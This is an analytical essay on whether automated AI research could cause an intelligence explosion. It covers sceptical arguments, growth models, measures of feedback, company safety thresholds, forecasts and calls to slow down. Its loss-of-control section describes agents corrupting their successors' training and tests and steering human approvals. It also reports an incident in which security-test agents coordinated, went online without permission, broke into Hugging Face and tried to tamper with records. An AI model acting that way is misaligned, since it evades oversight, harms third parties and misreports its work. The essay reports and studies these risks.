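Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) questioned the idea that intelligence is a quantity inside a brain or a program that can be increased in isolation. He argued that intelligence is always suited to a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus would probably not keep it alive for long, and children who grow up without human company don't acquire most human abilities. Even a genius relies on language, books, tools and other people, so in his view civilisation invents things, rather than any single brain. Civilisation already improves itself, and he thought science still advances at a roughly steady pace because its problems get harder as the effort put into them grows.

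Chollet is right that an isolated program would be a poor inventor. But the brain matters as well as its surroundings, since a chimpanzee brought up in a human home doesn't learn physics. AI systems also start with much of what civilisation has written and can use its software. Thousands of them can work together, and developers can copy them or run them faster, which no earlier civilisation could do with its scientists. Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace depends on how one measures progress, just as the chip figures do.

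Chollet's argument is more convincing as a description of what does the improving. At present, that is a whole company, with its staff, chips, data and customers, rather than a model alone. A good test would be to let a large group of agents do research for a long time without new ideas or data from people. If they stopped making discoveries, that would support his argument.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

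In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported. He thinks such a dramatic claim needs strong evidence, but he finds reasons to doubt it, including that ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, physical limits constrain it, and huge past increases in computing power brought much smaller gains in performance.

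One argument Thorstad criticizes comes from Chalmers, who noted that a fairly small advantage in ability was enough for Turing to invent a computer when an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that even if this is true of people, it doesn't show that the returns would stay high through many later rounds of machines. The comparison with Turing therefore doesn't supply the support missing from Good's fifth premise.

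Defenders of the growth assumption now have more evidence than they had in 2024. Researchers have estimated the returns to AI research, and METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and a pace that has doubled once may not double again. Thorstad is therefore still right that nobody has established the assumption, though the same estimates give no good reason to be confident that it is false. The record of performance is also less discouraging than it looks, because a gain can seem small on one scale and large on another, as with chess ratings.

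### Lambert and friction

Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI and expects large changes within a few years. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" in Interconnects because he thinks friction will use up much of the gain. He describes three kinds:

- Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together.
- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can direct three or four, fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
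- People at the top of a company still decide which projects get chips. Lambert considers this a minor source of friction, but one that will never go away.

He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight, and warns that the start of an S-shaped curve always feels exponential. Even so, he thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers.

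Some of this friction should decrease as AI improves. If a model learned to plan research well, it could assign tasks to the other 300 agents, although people would still have to trust its plan. By Burtsev's formula, improvements can keep multiplying even if friction removes much of each one's benefit. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't measure them, so he can't show they are large enough to prevent acceleration.

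METR's finding is consistent with Lambert's view, because the trend is still a line after becoming twice as steep. His earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, predicted that AI would not be intelligent enough to cause seismic shifts in the nature of particular fields, but mathematics already looks like a difficult case for that prediction. A better test of his present view would be whether AI systems come up with an approach as important as training models to reason was. Lambert doubts that they will, and *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that current systems are probably better at exploiting an existing approach than at creating a new one.

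### A ceiling or a slower climb

Even if AI overcame every bottleneck, it would presumably reach some limit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best program for a given chip. There are also limits to what intelligence can do. A perfect chess player who starts without a queen can still lose to a good one, and no amount of thought makes a chaotic system predictable far in advance. An explosion could also stop well below all of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

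A ceiling limits how far AI can go, whereas bottlenecks and harder ideas can make it go more slowly without limiting where it ends up. People often treat these as the same objection, but a ceiling helps the sceptic only if it is low. The standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K is:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Suppose that ability has a natural scale, that AI starts at the human level and at first doubles in ability every three months, and that the ceiling is 1,000 times the human level. AI then reaches 100 times the human level after about 20 months, only two weeks later than it would with no ceiling. It reaches 500 times the human level after about 30 months, a delay of three months. In this example, AI would far surpass people well before the ceiling slowed it much.

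There is little reason to expect a ceiling near the human level that could stop the acceleration early. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and chess and Go programs have gone far beyond the best human players. Even if the best machine could only match the best scientist, developers could still run many copies of it at high speed.

A slower climb would support the sceptic's case much better. If each doubling took three years instead of three months, AI would need about 20 years to reach 100 times the human level, and people could study each system before building the next. Present data can't show how far away a ceiling is. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* predicts that the returns to research will fall as software approaches the limit of what its chips can do, but says they could stay high for a while if today's systems are far from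 that limit.

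## What would show that acceleration had begun, and why would it be dangerous?

If a company's models start to improve twice as fast, AI may be speeding up its own development, or the company may have bought more chips and hired more people. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if the company stopped adding chips and staff. Benchmark scores could rise at the same rate in either case, so Burtsev recommends measuring, over several generations of models, how much each gain helps the next and how quickly research gets harder.

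### Signs of feedback

Four measurements would help, though each could mislead on its own:

| Measurement | What feedback would look like | What else could cause it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency compared with research effort | Efficiency grows faster and faster while staff and compute stay level | A single breakthrough or better data | Rough estimates, mostly from before 2025 |
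| Generation time | Each successor starts work on the next one sooner | More chips for each training run | Release dates, but not when a company starts using a model itself |
| Research gain from each new model | Research effort rises by 15 percent or more for each point on Epoch's index | Staff getting better at using the tools | Surveys of employees |
| Human interventions | Fewer are needed and the results are just as good | People checking less | Figures that companies choose to publish |

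Comparing efficiency with effort is the most informative of these, but effort has several components. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each one by its share of spending. Suppose a company spends 30 percent of its research budget on researchers, whose number doubles in a year. It spends 60 percent on compute for experiments, which triples, and 10 percent on running AI agents, which grows 100-fold. Total effort then rises by 2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 100^0.1, or about 3.8-fold. If algorithmic efficiency only triples, the return to research is about 0.8. The company is making fast progress, but its research effort is growing even faster.

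Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real company. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running agents for research, and very little on the training compute of models since 2024. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among the inputs, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

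The share of research spending that goes on agents would be useful to know even by itself, because in one version of their model, a better AI system raises research effort in proportion to that share. Older studies suggest that one more point on Epoch's index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old model. Acceleration sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by at least 15 percent, so agents would have to account for at least half of all research spending. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different tasks and models. OpenAI's coding agents increased their share of its research compute 100-fold in six months, so they must have started at 1 percent or less. Outsiders don't know how high the share is now.

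Counts of AI activity are easier to get but less useful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. When OpenAI worked on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, its agents generated text in 88 hours that would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read. We can learn little from these figures about how much research improved. Pistillo and colleagues would rather know how independently AI works on each type of task, and whether AI leads every step of any line of research. A company-wide average could hide a small research loop that already runs almost without people.

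### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that call for extra precautions when AI reaches certain levels of research ability. Anthropic's threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress, and in November 2026 the company declared the threshold met. What Anthropic must now do is less clear. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which.

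OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement:

- At the "High" level, a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI must then strengthen its security.
- At the "Critical" level, AI research is fully automated. One test is whether a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

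Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 sets one level at AI that has substantially accelerated progress and another at AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. It calls for stronger protection of the model's weights at both levels. Anthropic is the only one of the three companies known to have declared that such a threshold has been reached. The other two companies' frameworks may have changed since 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

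None of these thresholds tests whether an acceleration would sustain itself. AI could meet Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of progress, even if the pace then stayed constant. The feedback could also become self-sustaining while progress was still close to its usual speed.

The companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, and outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's judgements. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise staff survey. Much of the other evidence was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that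 Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The September 2026 paper

Some of the people building these systems have joined their critics in warning about what might follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This definition is looser than Good's because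 it doesn't require machines to surpass people at everything.

They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If the returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

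This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 covers only the central estimates for three areas of AI research, and the uncertainty around each is large. Davidson and Houlden's model also gives a much gentler acceleration at the low end of that range.

Chan and colleagues find the evidence on bottlenecks mixed. They have no direct evidence of how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress. They expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, although AI can generate its own practice problems in subjects where a program can check the answers. They conclude that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. In their view, AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for one but is probably getting close. The evidence supports these conclusions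 better than it supports any particular speed or date.

### Ten times as fast, without a Singularity

Suppose AI progress became ten times as fast and then stayed at that pace, with no further acceleration. The table shows how much progress would take place in various periods, measured in time at the old pace:

| | Old pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a three-month safety test | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
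| Between releases six months apart | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| In a four-month lead over a rival | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| While a law takes two years to pass | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the middle column. In the last column, by the time a company finished a three-month test, the tested model would be 2.5 years out of date at the old pace of progress, so the company would be tempted to test less. Customers and governments would also see progress in much larger jumps, with less chance to learn from small failures before facing a far more capable system.

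AI doesn't speed up all defences equally. Chan and colleagues expect it to help both attackers and defenders in computer security, where most of the work is digital. Biology is more worrying because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

A lead would matter more too. Even if a rival sped up equally, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. If only the leader sped up, the gap would keep growing. Chan and colleagues fear that a government could turn a modest lead into a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Companies and parts of a government could also escape the checks that others normally place on them.

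### How people could lose control

Faster research gives companies a reason to remove people from the process. If agents finish in an hour what used to take a week, a day's wait for human approval becomes the main delay. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of work, review and decisions to AI "handoff". They think it has progressed least for decisions.

The danger is that companies might hand these jobs to a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. An agent that has learned to get high scores by cheating may reward the same kind of cheating when it scores its successor's answers during training, and if it also writes the safety tests, they may fail to detect the problem. The successor would then be more capable but have the same flaw, and would help build the next system. This could happen even if the agent didn't plan to corrupt its successor,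 though Pistillo and colleagues also worry about deliberate sabotage.

Each new generation adds to the risk that a serious flaw will escape the tests and pass to every later system. If the chance of this is 5 percent per generation, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations is about 40 percent. People would have a decade to notice and fix the problem if there were one generation a year, but only one year if there were ten.

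Current tests may miss such flaws. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Human approval may not be a reliable safeguard either. In one trial, people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. It would help to know how often they would have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that an agent can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes.

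AI agents have already coordinated against their developer's restrictions. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete computer security tests separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident doesn't show that agents can pass a flaw on to their successors, which remains a prediction. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because a company could give too much authority to a flawed system at today's pace. Faster progress would leave less time to discover the mistake.

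### Reasons to expect more time

Chan and colleagues accept that uneven abilities and slow physical work could delay the effects. AI could also speed up safety research, and if new methods spread quickly between companies, perhaps no company would get far ahead.

Adoption has been slow so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. This is good evidence that most of the economy will have time to adapt.

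Slow adoption is less reassuring about the AI companies, because they can use a new model for research long before anyone else adopts it. The staff who reported the largest gains at Anthropic were using a model that the company hadn't released. Slow adoption could still reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but it wouldn't stop feedback through software. A bottleneck inside the companies would stop that feedback. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR found no evidence of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but the company redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

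### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. Cunningham and colleagues quote a forecast by Clark and a METR study from August 2025, while The Indian Express reports OpenAI's target. Pistillo and colleagues cite a November 2026 forecast whose title gives the latest view of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

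| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and AI safety | Target of March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can complete research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, from tentative extrapolations |
| Clark | AI could build its own successor without help | 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
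| METR's 2025 study | Effective training compute grows three times as fast | By 2029: 20 percent (experts), 8 percent (superforecasters) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company may set goals optimistically to motivate staff and attract investors. Clark's forecast is about what AI could do, so it could come true without acceleration if research became harder quickly enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much stricter, since AI could automate its own development and still be worse than good professionals in a few occupations.

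These differences explain some of the twenty-year gap between Clark and the institute's panel, but probably not all of it, because a system that could build its own successor would presumably help with the remaining occupations too. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to give the later dates less weight, though success on tests doesn't always carry over to ordinary work.

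### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as KSL reports. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

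METR estimated that Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that slowed down alone could lose its lead to a less careful rival. But it shows that a call for restraint achieves little without an agreement that binds everyone. The AI Futures Project proposes such an agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

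Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to limit how quickly AI capabilities rise, to verify international agreements and to pause particular jobs in data centres. They acknowledge that delay has drawbacks, such as later medical cures, and that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favoured.

Any such limit would require much better information than companies now publish. Governments could count chips fairly easily, and capping them would slow progress that depends on buying more. But a cap alone wouldn't stop a self-sustaining acceleration. To detect and slow such an acceleration, governments would also need to know how fast the software was improving and how much of that improvement came from AI.
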